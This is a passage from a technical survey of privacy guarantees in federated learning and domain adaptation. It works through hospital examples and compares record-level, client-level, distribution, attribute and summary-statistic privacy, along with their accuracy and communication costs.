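"Local differential privacy" originally meant that people randomise their own data before anyone collects it. In federated learning, it often refers to the first row of the table. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) uses the term this way and calls the second row "central". The word "local" can mislead a hospital manager, because this kind of noise protects individual patients but not the hospital's case mix.

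The two client-level guarantees cover the distribution, since they limit the effect of swapping a client's whole dataset for another, but they can require too much noise when there are few clients. If each client clips its update to a length of 1, replacing one of N clients moves their average by up to 2/N. This is the same sensitivity as for a class average, with clients in place of images. With 10,000 phones, the noise added to an average update of 512 numbers has a length of 0.02. With four hospitals, it has a length of 56, and no signal survives. If the clients don't trust the server and add client-level noise themselves, each hospital's message has a sensitivity of 2, and its noise has a length of 224.

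Masks can reduce the record-level noise each client needs to add. If four hospitals each add noise with half the required standard deviation and send masked messages, the server's total contains the full amount, because the variances of independent noise add up. But if three of the hospitals collude, they can subtract their own data and noise from the total, leaving the fourth protected by only half the required noise.

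### Hiding 1,000 records at once

Record-level privacy also limits the effect of larger changes to a dataset. Changing k records one at a time multiplies the probability of a message by at most e^ε at each step, and so by at most e^(kε) in total. This property is called group privacy.

If a hospital's pneumonia share rises from 30% to 40% of 10,000 scans, 1,000 records change. With an epsilon of 1 per record, differential privacy allows the probability of a given output to differ between the two datasets by a factor of up to e^1,000, which is too large to guarantee that the change stays hidden.

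To get an epsilon of 1 for the whole group, the hospital has to set the count's sensitivity to 1,000. The Laplace noise then has a scale of 1,000 scans, as large as the gap it must hide, and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Even then, an attacker choosing between 30% and 40% is right about 70% of the time. The other hospitals can no longer use the figure to correct for label shift, because they would need to distinguish 30% from 40% to do so.

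The conflict disappears only for very small clients. At a clinic with ten scans, a shift from 30% to 40% changes only one record, so the record-level guarantee covers it. Naseri and colleagues consider using group privacy to turn record-level guarantees into client-level ones, but conclude that the bound is very loose because it must cover all of a client's records.

### Why more rounds need more noise

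Suppose a client sends the same class average in each of 20 rounds, with fresh noise each time. The server can average the 20 messages, which divides the noise by √20, or about 4.5. To reveal no more than one message would, the client has to make the noise in each round about 4.5 times as large. In general, the noise needed per round grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

For a class of 10,000 images, sending summaries in 20 rounds instead of one raises the length of the noise vector from 0.02 to 0.10, which a classifier can tolerate. For a class of 100 images, the length rises from 2.2 to 10. Methods in which clients send their summaries only once, such as FedPFT and FedCGS, avoid this increase.

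A client that leaves earlier rounds out of its privacy accounting gets much less protection than it calculates. Naseri and colleagues criticise weak differential privacy, a defence that adds a little noise in each round without tracking the total privacy loss, because its true epsilon becomes very large.

### Noise on Gaussians: DP-FedPFT

Beitollahi and colleagues also developed a differentially private version of FedPFT, in which each client fits a single Gaussian per class and adds noise to its mean and covariance. They show that one record can change the mean by 2/n and the covariance by 6/n, for a combined sensitivity of 6.3/n. They note that sending second moments instead of the covariance would cut the combined sensitivity to 2.8/n. FedCGS and GH-OFL already send second moments, so they would suit this kind of noise.

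With an epsilon of 1 and 50 clients, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.4% on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and from 60.2% to 57.0% on CIFAR-100. These losses seem small for a strong guarantee, but the guarantee has three problems.

First, they set delta to one over the number of images in the class. A delta of this size permits the complete exposure of one image per class, as the example of publishing a random record shows.

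The theorem divides the noise by n, the client's total number of records, which is correct if the client has only one class. With several classes, the noise in each class average should be divided by the size of that class. The 6,084 training images of Caltech-101 come to about 122 per client, unevenly divided among the classes. For a class with 12 images, the theorem's formula with n = 12 gives noise of about 1.5 per feature, while the whole feature vector has a length of at most 1. A classifier could hardly learn 101 classes from averages that noisy. The reported 86% accuracy would make more sense if the noise were based on the client total of 122, but then it would be ten times too weak for this class, and the real epsilon would be nearer 10 than 1. Checking this would require reading the code that sets the noise.

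The theorem doesn't cover the class counts, which the server also needs. The client could add Laplace noise to them with almost no loss of accuracy, but as in the first example, the noise would not hide a large client's class mix.

### Noise on prototypes: MPFT and VPDR

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MPFT, add Gaussian noise to each prototype. Following an earlier method, they consider a standard deviation of 0.01 per feature enough for privacy (noise of standard deviation s = 0.05, multiplied by a factor q = 0.2). On 50 classes of DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, accuracy on the other clients' domains was 80.6% with this noise and 80.8% without. Noise 50 times as strong lowered it to 79.0%.

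By the formula above, noise of 0.01 gives an epsilon of 1 only if the class has about 1,000 images and the client clips each image's feature vector to a length of 1. If the client instead uploads randomly chosen feature vectors, as MPFT allows, the sensitivity is 2 regardless of class size, so the noise would have to be about 1,000 times as strong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may still use the statistical information in prototypes to infer membership or attributes.

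Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, point out that noisy prototypes in earlier methods, MPFT among them, typically came without clipping of each example or a full account of the privacy spent, and so had no formal guarantee. Their own method, VPDR, has both. It also distributes the noise unevenly, on the grounds that some features matter more than others for telling classes apart:

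1. The client scores each feature by how much it varies between classes compared with how much it varies within them.
2. It picks the top fifth of the features. The choice depends on private data, so it adds Laplace noise to the scores first, which uses a tenth of the epsilon.
3. It clips the two groups of features separately, and adds less noise to the chosen group.
4. During local training, an extra loss keeps the lengths of the feature vectors close to the clipping limit, so that clipping destroys less information.

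With the default settings, the client adds about 0.6 times as much noise to the chosen features as it would if it treated all features alike, and about 1.7 times as much to the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that this is at least as private as equal noise. On Caltech-Office, with four clients, 20 rounds and an epsilon of 1, VPDR raised the average accuracy of FedProto, which exchanges one prototype per class, from 90.8% to 93.4%.

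The published settings seem unlikely to produce this gain. The method limits the scores to between 0 and 0.1. With 103 chosen features, 20 rounds and an epsilon of 0.1 for this step, the Laplace noise formula gives a scale of about 4,000, so the choice of features would be practically random.

The noise on the prototypes themselves is also very large. One of the four clients holds photographs from a single camera and trains on 30% of its 157 images, or about five per class. Over 20 rounds, its noise vectors would be more than 100 times as long as the clipping limit, so its prototypes would give the server no information. The equal-noise version still scored 81% on that client's images. This accuracy probably comes from the pretrained encoder and each client's training on its own data. A comparison with clients that share nothing would test this, but the main results compare only the two kinds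 of noise.

Wang and colleagues also ran two attacks on the prototypes. The first, which tests whether an image was in the training set, had an AUC of 0.67 without noise and 0.51 with an epsilon of 1. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The second tries to reconstruct the features, and its success rate fell from 100% to about 20%. Both attacks target individual records, so they don't show whether the server could estimate a client's class mix.

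### The noise level can reveal the class size

The server may be able to infer a client's class mix from the noise. In VPDR, as in the example with 512 features, the noise for a class is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images the client has in that class. Because the server knows epsilon, delta, the number of rounds and the clipping limit, it can work out n from the spread of the values in a noisy prototype.

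For example, a prototype with a scatter of 0.099 per feature comes from a class with about 100 images, and one with a scatter of 0.033 comes from a class with about 300. Each prototype has 512 features, so chance errors in the scatter are only about 3%. The prototype's own values add to the scatter, but by less than 10% for a class of 100 images. Smaller classes have more noise, so the estimate of class size is more accurate for the classes that the noise protects best.

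A client can prevent this by adding the same amount of noise to every class, based on a publicly known minimum class size. If the minimum is 100, a class of 10,000 images gets 100 times as much noise as it needs. Alternatively, the client can publish a noisy count for each class and calibrate the noise to it, which restores the formal guarantee for records but discloses the class mix.

### Does noise stop property inference in practice?

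Naseri and colleagues tested the guarantees against attacks on model updates. In the main experiment on properties, between 5 and 30 participants trained a model to recognise gender in photographs of faces. The attacker tried to tell whether another participant's training batches contained people of a certain race. Only the attacker and its target had such photographs. The table gives the AUC of the attack:

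| Noise | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants | 30 participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Record-level, ε = 10.7 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Client-level, ε = 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Adding participants made the attack useless, while the noise made almost no difference. A federation of four hospitals has so few participants that it falls at the end of this table where the attack works.

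The theory predicts this for record-level noise, because the guarantee doesn't cover properties of a whole dataset. Client-level noise should have worked, but an epsilon of 8.1 lets a message be about 3,300 times as likely when a client takes part as when it doesn't. Naseri and colleagues chose this value because the model failed to learn at lower ones. With ten participants, the model's accuracy was 89% without noise, 83% with an epsilon of 8.1 and 57% with an epsilon of 4.7.

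The same kinds of noise worked well against attacks on records. In a federation of four participants that classified CIFAR-100 images, a malicious server could tell whether an image was in a participant's training set 91% of the time. Record-level noise with an epsilon of 8.6 reduced the attack's success rate to 53%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 68%.

The experiments cover one property in one dataset, and the attacker had to detect the property, not estimate its share. A more precise attack would probably be no easier to stop, because a large client needs enough noise to hide 1,000 records, whatever the attacker does with the message.

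### Private optimal transport

Methods that compare whole distributions need a different kind of noise. In optimal transport, one record can affect every pair in the plan. Suppose a client matches scans at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with four atom points in order. If it replaces the scan at 0 with one at 4, the first point's partner moves from 0 to 1, the second's from 1 to 2, and so on. A client that adds noise to the matches has to allow for all four changes.

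*Differentially Private Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Rakotomamonjy and Ralaivola, 2021) avoids this by adding the noise before the matching. The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces each feature vector to a single number by projecting it onto a random direction. Sorting these numbers is enough to find the optimal matching, and the distance is an average over many such directions. The method adds Gaussian noise to every projected number, so the privacy guarantee also covers the sorting and everything computed from it.

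Changing one record changes only that record's projected values. If two versions of a record differ by at most 1 and a client projects d features onto k random directions, the expected squared change is at most k/d, or about 0.26 for 784 features and 200 directions. A privacy guarantee must also cover unlucky draws of the directions, and for a delta of 0.00001 the proven limit on the squared change is about 8. An approximation that assumes a normal distribution gives 0.36, which would allow noise almost five times smaller. Rakotomamonjy and Ralaivola say the approximation isn't rigorous, and they use the proven limit in their adaptation experiments.

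In those experiments, the source data is public and labelled, and the target's data is private and unlabelled. In each step, the target computes a noisy distance between its features and the source's, and publishes the direction in which the encoder should change to reduce it. The tasks included handwritten digits, photographs of office products and a shift from computer-generated to real images. With an epsilon of 10, the method was about as accurate as it was without noise, and on all but two difficult tasks it did better than an approach that adds noise to clipped gradients. On the three datasets tested with different values of epsilon, accuracy barely changed between epsilons of 3 and 10.

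The noise does little damage because it blurs both sets of features in the same way. Rakotomamonjy and Ralaivola prove that the blurred distance is zero only if the two original distributions are identical. The blurred distance is therefore a sound objective for adaptation, but the noise also never makes two different distributions look the same. If hospital T added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of its 2,500 projected scans, the average would be off by only about 0.02, and anyone could correct the variance by subtracting the known variance of the noise.

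The method protects only the target. That is enough if the source is a public dataset, but hospitals A, B and C would also need guarantees for their own records. Rakotomamonjy and Ralaivola also discuss a 2019 method by LeTien, Habrard and Sebban that applies random projections to optimal transport for domain adaptation. That method is impractical for large problems because it has to compute the transport plan for the full dataset.

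*Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* (Bassily, Mohri and Suresh, 2022) presents a theoretical method that weights public source examples to resemble a private target, and adds noise to the optimisation that finds the weights. The resulting predictor has a bound on its target error and a privacy guarantee for the target's records. But the weights have to describe the target to be useful, so publishing them could reveal T's class mix in the same way as the weights that correct for label shift.

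Nobody appears to have published a differentially private version of FedDaDiL. Adding record-level noise to a client's messages would make it harder to recover individual scans from the atoms, but it would hardly protect the barycentric coordinates, which the server can calculate from a client's average feature vector. For example, if two atoms' average feature vectors are 0.2 apart and T publishes its own average over 2,500 scans with an epsilon of 1, the noise along the line between the atoms is 0.004. The server can then calculate T's coordinate to within about 0.02.

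## Can the distribution itself be given a formal guarantee?

Differential privacy does not hide a large hospital's case mix because it compares datasets that differ in one record. Researchers have proposed three definitions that instead compare whole distributions or their properties. Unlike differential privacy, all three require the client to specify in advance what the secret is and what an attacker may already believe.

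### Distribution privacy

This definition keeps the inequality of differential privacy and replaces the two neighbouring datasets with two candidate distributions. The client lists pairs of distributions that nobody should be able to tell apart. A mechanism M has (ε, δ)-distribution privacy if, for every listed pair P and Q, in either order, and any set S of messages,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S | D drawn from P ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D) ∈ S | D drawn from Q ] + δ

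The dataset D is now random, so the probabilities account for both which patients came in and the noise. If an attacker initially thought P was twice as likely as Q, the message can raise those odds to at most 2e^ε when δ = 0. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs that the client didn't list.

*Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions* (Kawamoto and Murakami, 2018) introduced the definition for a single record, such as one location that a phone sends to a map service. The definition is easy to satisfy for one record. Suppose a hospital publishes the diagnosis on one random scan, without noise, and wants to hide whether its pneumonia share is 30% or 40%. A pneumonia diagnosis is 1.33 times as likely at 40% as at 30%, which gives an epsilon of only 0.29. But epsilons add up over independent records, so the bound for 10,000 labels is about 2,900, which is too large to be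 a useful guarantee.

Their own mechanism has the same limit. The phone slightly blurs its location, sends it among random dummy locations, and ignores the answers for the dummies. Hospital T could similarly mix public scans with its own when it queries a black-box model. Suppose T sends ten dummies for each of its 2,500 scans, and half of the dummies show pneumonia. Even if the dummies looked exactly like T's scans, a source that counted the pneumonia cases could still tell whether 30% or 40% of T's scans showed pneumonia about 93% of the time.

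*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) applied the definition to whole datasets. Its simplest mechanism adds Laplace noise to a published statistic, with a scale equal to the gap between the statistic's expected values under P and Q, divided by epsilon. The mechanism assumes that the statistic varies in the same way around both expected values. If the hospital publishes its pneumonia share, the gap is 10 percentage points, so an epsilon of 1 requires a scale of 10 points, the same as under group privacy.

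Without the assumption, the scale has to be the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest distance any probability mass has to move to turn one distribution of the statistic into the other. For 10,000 scans this is about 11 points, because very unlikely draws differ by slightly more than the averages do. Chen and Ohrimenko also prove a version that ignores draws with a total probability of delta, which brings the scale back to just over 10.

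The definition does require less noise than group privacy for statistics that are only related to the secret. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 on healthy scans and 3.0 on pneumonia scans. Its overall average is 1.6 if 30% of the scans show pneumonia and 1.8 if 40% do, so the noise needs a scale of 0.2. Under group privacy, the noise would have to cover the case where 1,000 scans each move across the feature's whole range. If the hospital clips the feature to between 0 and 4, that requires a scale of 0.4.

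### Attribute privacy

The definition of Zhang and colleagues, in *Attribute Privacy*, instead starts from a property of one column in a table. It builds on Pufferfish privacy, a general framework in which the data holder lists secrets, pairs of secrets to keep apart, and the data distributions that an attacker might consider possible. For two values a and b of the property and every distribution θ on the list, it requires

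Pr[ M(D) ∈ S | property = a, θ ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D) ∈ S | property = b, θ ] + δ

The property can describe the hospital's own records (the dataset version) or the population they were drawn from (the distributional version). Both versions assume that records are independent draws, and the distributional version also assumes that the parameters of all the columns have a known joint distribution.

The mechanism for the dataset version adds Gaussian noise with variance

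σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Here Δ is the gap in the statistic's expected value, and V is how much the statistic still varies when the property is fixed. If V is large enough, the hospital can publish the exact figure. For the pneumonia share itself, V is zero, so the hospital has to add noise. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, c is 4.84 and the noise has a standard deviation of 48 points, which makes the figure useless. The ∞-Wasserstein mechanism also satisfies this definition, and it needs the same scale of 10 points as before.

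How much less noise a hospital can add than group privacy requires depends on what it is willing to assume about its data. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four people and two yes/no attributes, where the data holder publishes how many people have one attribute and hides how many have the other. Group privacy needs a noise scale of 4/ε. If the holder assumes that the probability of having the published attribute is between 40% and 60%, whether or not a person has the hidden one, a scale of 1/ε is enough. If the probability can be between 30% and 70%, the scale is 2/ε, and if it can be anything, the scale is 4/ε again.

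Counting natural variation as protection also assumes that the attacker can't remove it. A rival hospital that already had many of the same patients' scans could subtract them, leaving less variation than V. Differential privacy, by contrast, holds even against someone who knows every record except one.

### Summary statistic privacy

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, dropped the comparison of candidates and measured how well an attacker can guess. If g is the secret and t is a tolerance, the privacy of a mechanism is

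Π = the highest probability, over all attackers, that |guess − g| ≤ t

A lower Π is better. The attacker knows the mechanism, has unlimited computing power and has a prior belief about the distribution. The drawback is distortion, the greatest distance between the true distribution and the released one.

Their mechanism divides the possible values of the secret into bins and, without adding random noise, releases a distribution whose secret lies at the middle of the bin containing the true value. With bins 25 percentage points wide, hospitals with pneumonia shares of 30% and 40% both publish 37.5%. If an attacker starts out thinking every share is equally likely, seeing the published share raises their chance of guessing the true one to within 2.5 points from 5% to 20%. Lin and colleagues prove that any mechanism that limits this chance to 20% must sometimes distort the share by more than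 10 points, while the bins distort it by at most 12.5.

However, hospitals with similar shares can fall on opposite sides of a bin edge. Those with shares of 49% and 51% publish 37.5% and 62.5%, so anyone can tell them apart. The definition allows this because it averages over the attacker's prior. A hospital that knows which two values it must hide can choose its bins so that both fall in the same one.

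| Guarantee | Mechanism | Average error in the published share | Chance of telling 30% from 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record-level differential privacy, ε = 1 | Laplace noise | 0.01 points | 100% |
| Group privacy for 1,000 records, ε = 1 | Laplace noise | 10 points | 70% |
| Distribution privacy, ε = 1 | Laplace noise | 10 points | 70% |
| Attribute privacy, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | Gaussian noise | 39 points | 54% |
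| Summary statistic privacy | Bins of 25 points | 7.5 points at 30%, 2.5 at 40% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues note that their metric covers only one secret, needs the attacker's prior, and gives no rule for what several releases reveal together. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) removes the last two limits. Its measure is the logarithm of the factor by which a message can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, under the worst possible prior. For four bins the factor is 4, which matches the rise from 5% to 20%. The logarithms add across releases, so two releases of this kind can multiply the chance by at most 16.

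### What the experiments found

Chen and Ohrimenko drew groups of 100 people from US census records and published five figures about each group: average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number of women, and the number of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. Without noise, an attacker guessed correctly from these figures 75% of the time. With distribution privacy at an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker did little better than chance.

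| Total error in the five figures | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group privacy | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |
| Distribution privacy | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Distribution privacy, noise only in the revealing direction | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |

The comparison overstates the advantage of the new mechanisms because the group privacy baseline protects all 100 records at once, although only 10 have to change to move the share from 45% to 55%. A baseline that protected 10 records would need about a tenth of the noise. Its error would be roughly 150 at an epsilon of 1, still four times the error of distribution privacy.

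None of the five figures can be much above 100, so an error of 177 makes them unusable. At an epsilon of 0.1, which stopped the attack, the error would be about twice as large. The last row of the table is more encouraging because if the secret moves the figures in one known direction, adding noise along that direction is enough to hide it.

Lin and colleagues tested their bins on the average daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages and on the 95th percentile of home internet traffic. On the Wikipedia data, the bins reached the theoretical limit and did better than differential privacy, attribute privacy and distribution privacy. However, the versions of attribute and distribution privacy in this test added independent noise to every record. Averaging over 117,277 records shrinks such noise about 340-fold, so it could not hide the average. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison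 is difficult.

### When the secret is the shift

Suppose hospital T may have a new scanner that adds 1.0 to the feature in the earlier example. With the new scanner, healthy and pneumonia scans average 2.0 and 4.0 instead of 1.0 and 3.0, and the best cut-off moves from 2.0 to 3.0. If T considers its choice of scanner a secret, it can list the old-scanner and new-scanner distributions as a pair and send its feature average with enough noise for an epsilon of 1.

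To choose the right cut-off, the server must tell the two candidates apart, which is the same test that an attacker faces. With an epsilon of 1, no rule based on T's message can be right more than 73% of the time under both candidates. The server could compromise on a cut-off of 2.5. If the classes are equally common and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, that gives an error rate of 8%, compared with 2.3% for the right cut-off. A smaller epsilon protects T better but makes the server's choice closer to a random guess.

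This applies to any adaptation method that depends on a message from T, because processing the message further can't add information. FADA would have to hide the features it is trying to align. FedDaDiL has the same problem if the coordinates must be kept secret. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have coordinates of ¾ and ¼ on atom 1, and their scans average 3.25 and 5.75. To hide which hospital it is, a client would need to add noise with a scale of about 2.5 to its average, which is half the distance between the averages of the two atoms. SHOT avoids the conflict only because T adapts on its own machines and sends nothing.

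Hiding everything about a distribution also removes information that the client didn't need to hide. Lin and colleagues point out that two distributions with different averages may also have arbitrarily different spreads. A mechanism that makes them indistinguishable has to destroy the information about the spread, even if only the average was secret. The information that the client doesn't need to hide may be enough for adaptation.

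### Hiding the class mix and sharing the classes

A source hospital may not mind if others learn what its healthy and pneumonia scans look like, as long as they don't learn how many it has of each. Its candidate distributions then have different class shares but the same distribution of features within each class. The hospital might send class averages without counts.

That isn't quite enough, because an average over more scans lies closer to the true class average. With 2,048 independent features, each with a variance of 0.25, the squared distance from the true average is about 0.17 for 3,000 scans and 0.13 for 4,000. Chance changes these figures by only about 3%, so a server that knew the true average could tell 3,000 scans from 4,000, though a difference in scanners would hide the effect.

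The hospital can remove the leak by using only a fixed number of scans from each class, say 500. The message then has the same distribution whether the pneumonia share is 30% or 40%, so the guarantee holds with an epsilon of zero and no added noise. The typical error in the class averages rises to 0.022 per feature, from 0.009 for a class of 3,000, but this is still small compared with the gap of 2.0 between the two classes on the useful feature in the example. The guarantee follows directly from the definition of distribution privacy, although nobody appears to have published this method as a defence for federated adaptation.

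The guarantee also covers anything the hospital later computes from the balanced subset, over any number of rounds. Most methods could therefore still run:

- MPFT, FedPFT, FedCGS and GH-OFL can build a classifier for equally common classes, and T can correct it for its own class mix.
- FedCOF can put the public number 500 into its covariance formula in place of the counts.
- KD3A, SHOT and black-box adaptation can start from source models trained on the subset. Their BatchNorm averages then describe an even mix.
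- FedDaDiL can learn its encoder and atoms from the subset.

The attacks by Ma and colleagues on model updates and by Shi and colleagues on shared predictions would at best recover the 50/50 mix, which is already public. Listo Zec and colleagues' target-aware method could not run, because its server needs the real class proportions.

The guarantee has three conditions. The number of scans per class has to be fixed without looking at the secret. Every class needs at least that many scans, which is hard for rare diseases. And the features within a class must not depend on the class share, which could fail if, for example, an epidemic brings in milder cases.

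T can't do the same, because it has no labels. It could balance its scans by predicted class, but prediction errors would reveal the class mix. If a classifier recognises 80% of healthy scans and 90% of pneumonia scans, 66% of the scans it flags as pneumonia really show it when T's pneumonia share is 30%, and 75% when it is 40%. The average features of the flagged scans would therefore depend on T's pneumonia share.

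### Hiding an attribute that has little to do with the shift

T might be willing to reveal its scanner and its case mix but not the proportion of its patients who are women. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 0.04 higher for women than for men. If T wants to hide whether 45% or 55% of its patients are women, the feature's expected average differs by 0.004 between the two cases. The average over 2,500 scans has a standard deviation of 0.02 from chance. By the formula of Zhang and colleagues, that variation is just enough for T to publish the average without adding noise, again with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001.

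This protection fails when the feature vector is long. If 2,048 independent features each differ by 0.004, the total gap is 0.18, or nine times the chance variation along that direction. Adding Gaussian noise to every feature would then produce a noise vector with a length of about 40. Chen and Ohrimenko's mechanism instead adds a single random amount, typically about 0.26, along the line between the averages for women and men, and adds no noise in the other 2,047 directions.

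T could therefore send its average for alignment, and a source could send class averages for MPFT, each giving up one direction in feature space. The client has to know that direction, which it could learn from public scans labelled by sex, for instance. Sending a covariance matrix, as in FedCGS, would need more noise, because the proportion of women affects covariances too. The defence fails if the shift lies along the same direction, as when a hospital differs from the others mainly in treating more women.

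Some statistics need no noise under the distributional version. Zhang and colleagues describe a school that publishes how many students are taller than 5 feet 6 inches while hiding the distribution of family income. In their model, income and height are linked only through gender. If the link between gender and income is weak enough, the school can publish the exact count.

Guarantees are harder to give for methods in which clients send messages over many rounds. Kawamoto and Murakami's epsilons add up when each message comes from fresh, independent records, but a client in training uses the same records in every round. Two messages that are harmless separately can then reveal a secret together, as when one is a random key and the other is the secret encrypted with that key. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses the general problem, but until there are practical rules for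 training, an attribute is easier to protect in one-shot methods.

### Nobody has tried this in a federation

Published work on federated learning and domain adaptation does not appear to use any of the three definitions. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) lists applications of the Pufferfish framework in smart-meter data, local energy markets and the trading of time series. Federated work still concentrates on records. For example, *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to model updates explicitly to protect individual records.

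The closest work is *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Several users each report a random value, an attacker sees only a noisy sum, and the secret is which distribution one user's value follows. Ding and colleagues prove that the noise needed depends only on that user's possible distributions. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, with 4,300 pneumonia cases in total. Hiding a ten-point difference in the share of C's scans that show pneumonia needs a noise scale of about 100 cases, or 2% of the total. Hiding the same difference at A needs about 600, or 14%. Ding and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets, but not in a federation.

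Some federated methods try to hide class proportions without using these definitions. *FedRC* (2023) proposes that clients add Gaussian noise to their class counts, with each client choosing its own noise strength. The noise largely cancels in an average over many clients, but it would not with four hospitals.

*Fed-CBS* (2022) uses encryption to limit what is disclosed about each client's class distribution. The server computes with encrypted class shares, and the party that selects clients for each round decrypts only the inner products of the clients' shares, which measure how similar their class mixes are. The selector also gets each client's inner product with itself. With two classes, this is 0.58 for a 30/70 split and 0.52 for a 40/60 split, so the selector can work out the split but not which class has the larger share.

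## What do the choices cost in communication and accuracy?

Hospitals will also choose between these methods based on how much data each one sends and how accurate a model it gives T. The amount of data is easier to calculate than the accuracy, because a message's definition determines its size.

### The size of one message

Take a federation like Office-Home, with 65 classes, a ResNet-101 network that turns each image into 2,048 features, and 4 bytes per number.

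| Message | Numbers | Size | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network (FedAvg, KD3A) | 44.5 million | 178 MB | every round |
| Dictionary, 3 atoms of 1,950 points (FedDaDiL) | 12.4 million | 49 MB | every round |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 components per class (FedPFT) | 2.7 million | 11 MB | once |
| Class sums and the matrix B (FedCGS) | 2.2 million | 9 MB | once |
| One average per class (MPFT) | 133,120 | 0.5 MB | once |
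| Class counts | 65 | 260 bytes | once |

A dictionary takes K × n × (d + C) numbers, for K atoms of n points, d features and C classes. A mixture with K components per class takes (2d + 1) × K × C, because each component has a weight, plus an average and a variance for every feature. (The network's 178 MB includes an output layer for 1,000 classes. A layer for 65 classes would save about 8 MB.)

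Sending a full covariance matrix for each class, as CCVR does, would take 545 MB, three times the size of the network. Beitollahi and colleagues found that mixtures with a single variance per component gave the best balance between size and accuracy. They also store each number in 2 bytes, which halves the size.

An Office-Home client has about 3,900 images on average, and their feature vectors take up 32 MB in total. One round of dictionary learning sends more than that, so the reason to share a dictionary instead of raw features is privacy, not bandwidth.

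A mixture is smaller than the raw features only if the client has enough images. Beitollahi and colleagues put the threshold at about 2dKC images, but each image takes d numbers to send, so the threshold should be about 2KC. With K = 10 components per class and C = 65 classes, that is 1,300 images, or an average of two per component, so a mixture near the threshold does little to hide individual records. With the same settings, Hospital A's 6,000 scans would give about nine per component.

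### The traffic of a whole training run

Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues report that a dictionary takes 34.6% as many bits as the network on average. Using the formula with their best settings for reconstruction gives 28% on Office-Home, 7% on Caltech-Office and 72% on Adaptiope. Adaptiope has 36,900 images in 123 classes and needs four atoms of 3,690 points.

The comparison covers only FedDaDiL's dictionary stage. The source clients first train the encoder with FedAvg, and each uploads the network 12 times. These uploads total 2.1 GB per client, as much as 43 rounds of dictionary learning. FedDaDiL's total can still be lower than KD3A's. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues ran KD3A for 100 rounds on Office-Home, which takes 17.8 GB per source client. FedDaDiL would need more than 300 dictionary rounds to exceed that.

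The difference is larger for T, which receives 535 MB per round in KD3A with three sources. In FedDaDiL, T downloads the encoder once and then exchanges 49 MB in each direction per round.

The first version of FedDaDiL sends less data because it transmits only a batch of points from each atom. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues give the message size as 2¹⁸ bytes for a batch of 128 points with 2,048 features, but 2¹⁸ is the number of feature values in one atom's batch. With three atoms, labels over 65 classes and 4 bytes per value, the message is about 3.2 MB, which is still very small.

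Removing the server halves the number of messages, as Clain and colleagues point out, because each of the N clients sends its atoms to one peer instead of exchanging them with a server in both directions. The mixture version also shrinks each message, which would take about 3.2 MB if each of three atoms had one component per class. Its aggregation variant uses two peers per client, which brings the number of messages back to 2N.

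In black-box adaptation, most of the traffic goes from T to the sources. If T sends 2,500 uncompressed images of 224 × 224 pixels, each source receives 376 MB in a single transfer. A source that returns one class and one probability per image sends back 20 KB.

Another way to save bandwidth is to freeze most of a large network and train small add-on modules, called adapters. *FedSDAF* (2025) describes such a method for models that must work on unseen domains. Each client shares one adapter and keeps a second, domain-specific one private. Traffic is 2.27 MB per client per round, compared with 13.65 MB for FedAvg in the same experiment. The split between shared and private adapters resembles FedDaDiL's shared atoms and private coordinates, and raises the same question of what someone could infer about the private part from the shared one.

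A smaller network also saves traffic but can lose accuracy. *Domain Borders Are There to Be Crossed With Federated Few-Shot Adaptation* (2025) reports this trade-off for a method in which the target client has a few labelled images. On Office-Home, the method reached 70.9% accuracy with ten labelled images per class, while SHOT reached 71.8% without any.

### Computing time at the target

KD3A leaves most of the work to T, and the time this takes grows quickly with the number of sources. *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization* compares KD3A with FACT and with its own method, GALA, on images of digits:

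| Seconds per round | 3 sources | 5 sources | 7 sources | 9 sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KD3A | 51 | 216 | 1,030 | 5,600 |
| FACT | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| GALA | 17 | 18 | 22 | 22 |

The time roughly doubles with each added source, as it would if the program scored every possible subset. The paper attributes the growth to the step that scores the sources, which goes through many combinations of them. KD3A's published formula needs only one score for all the sources together and one with each source left out, or ten scores for nine sources. A better program could probably avoid the doubling, and with three sources the delay hardly matters.

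### Accuracy on shared benchmarks

The table gives the average accuracy when each domain in turn is the target.

| Method | Office 31 | Office-Home | Adaptiope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, no adaptation | 86.4% | 76.0% | 68.1% |
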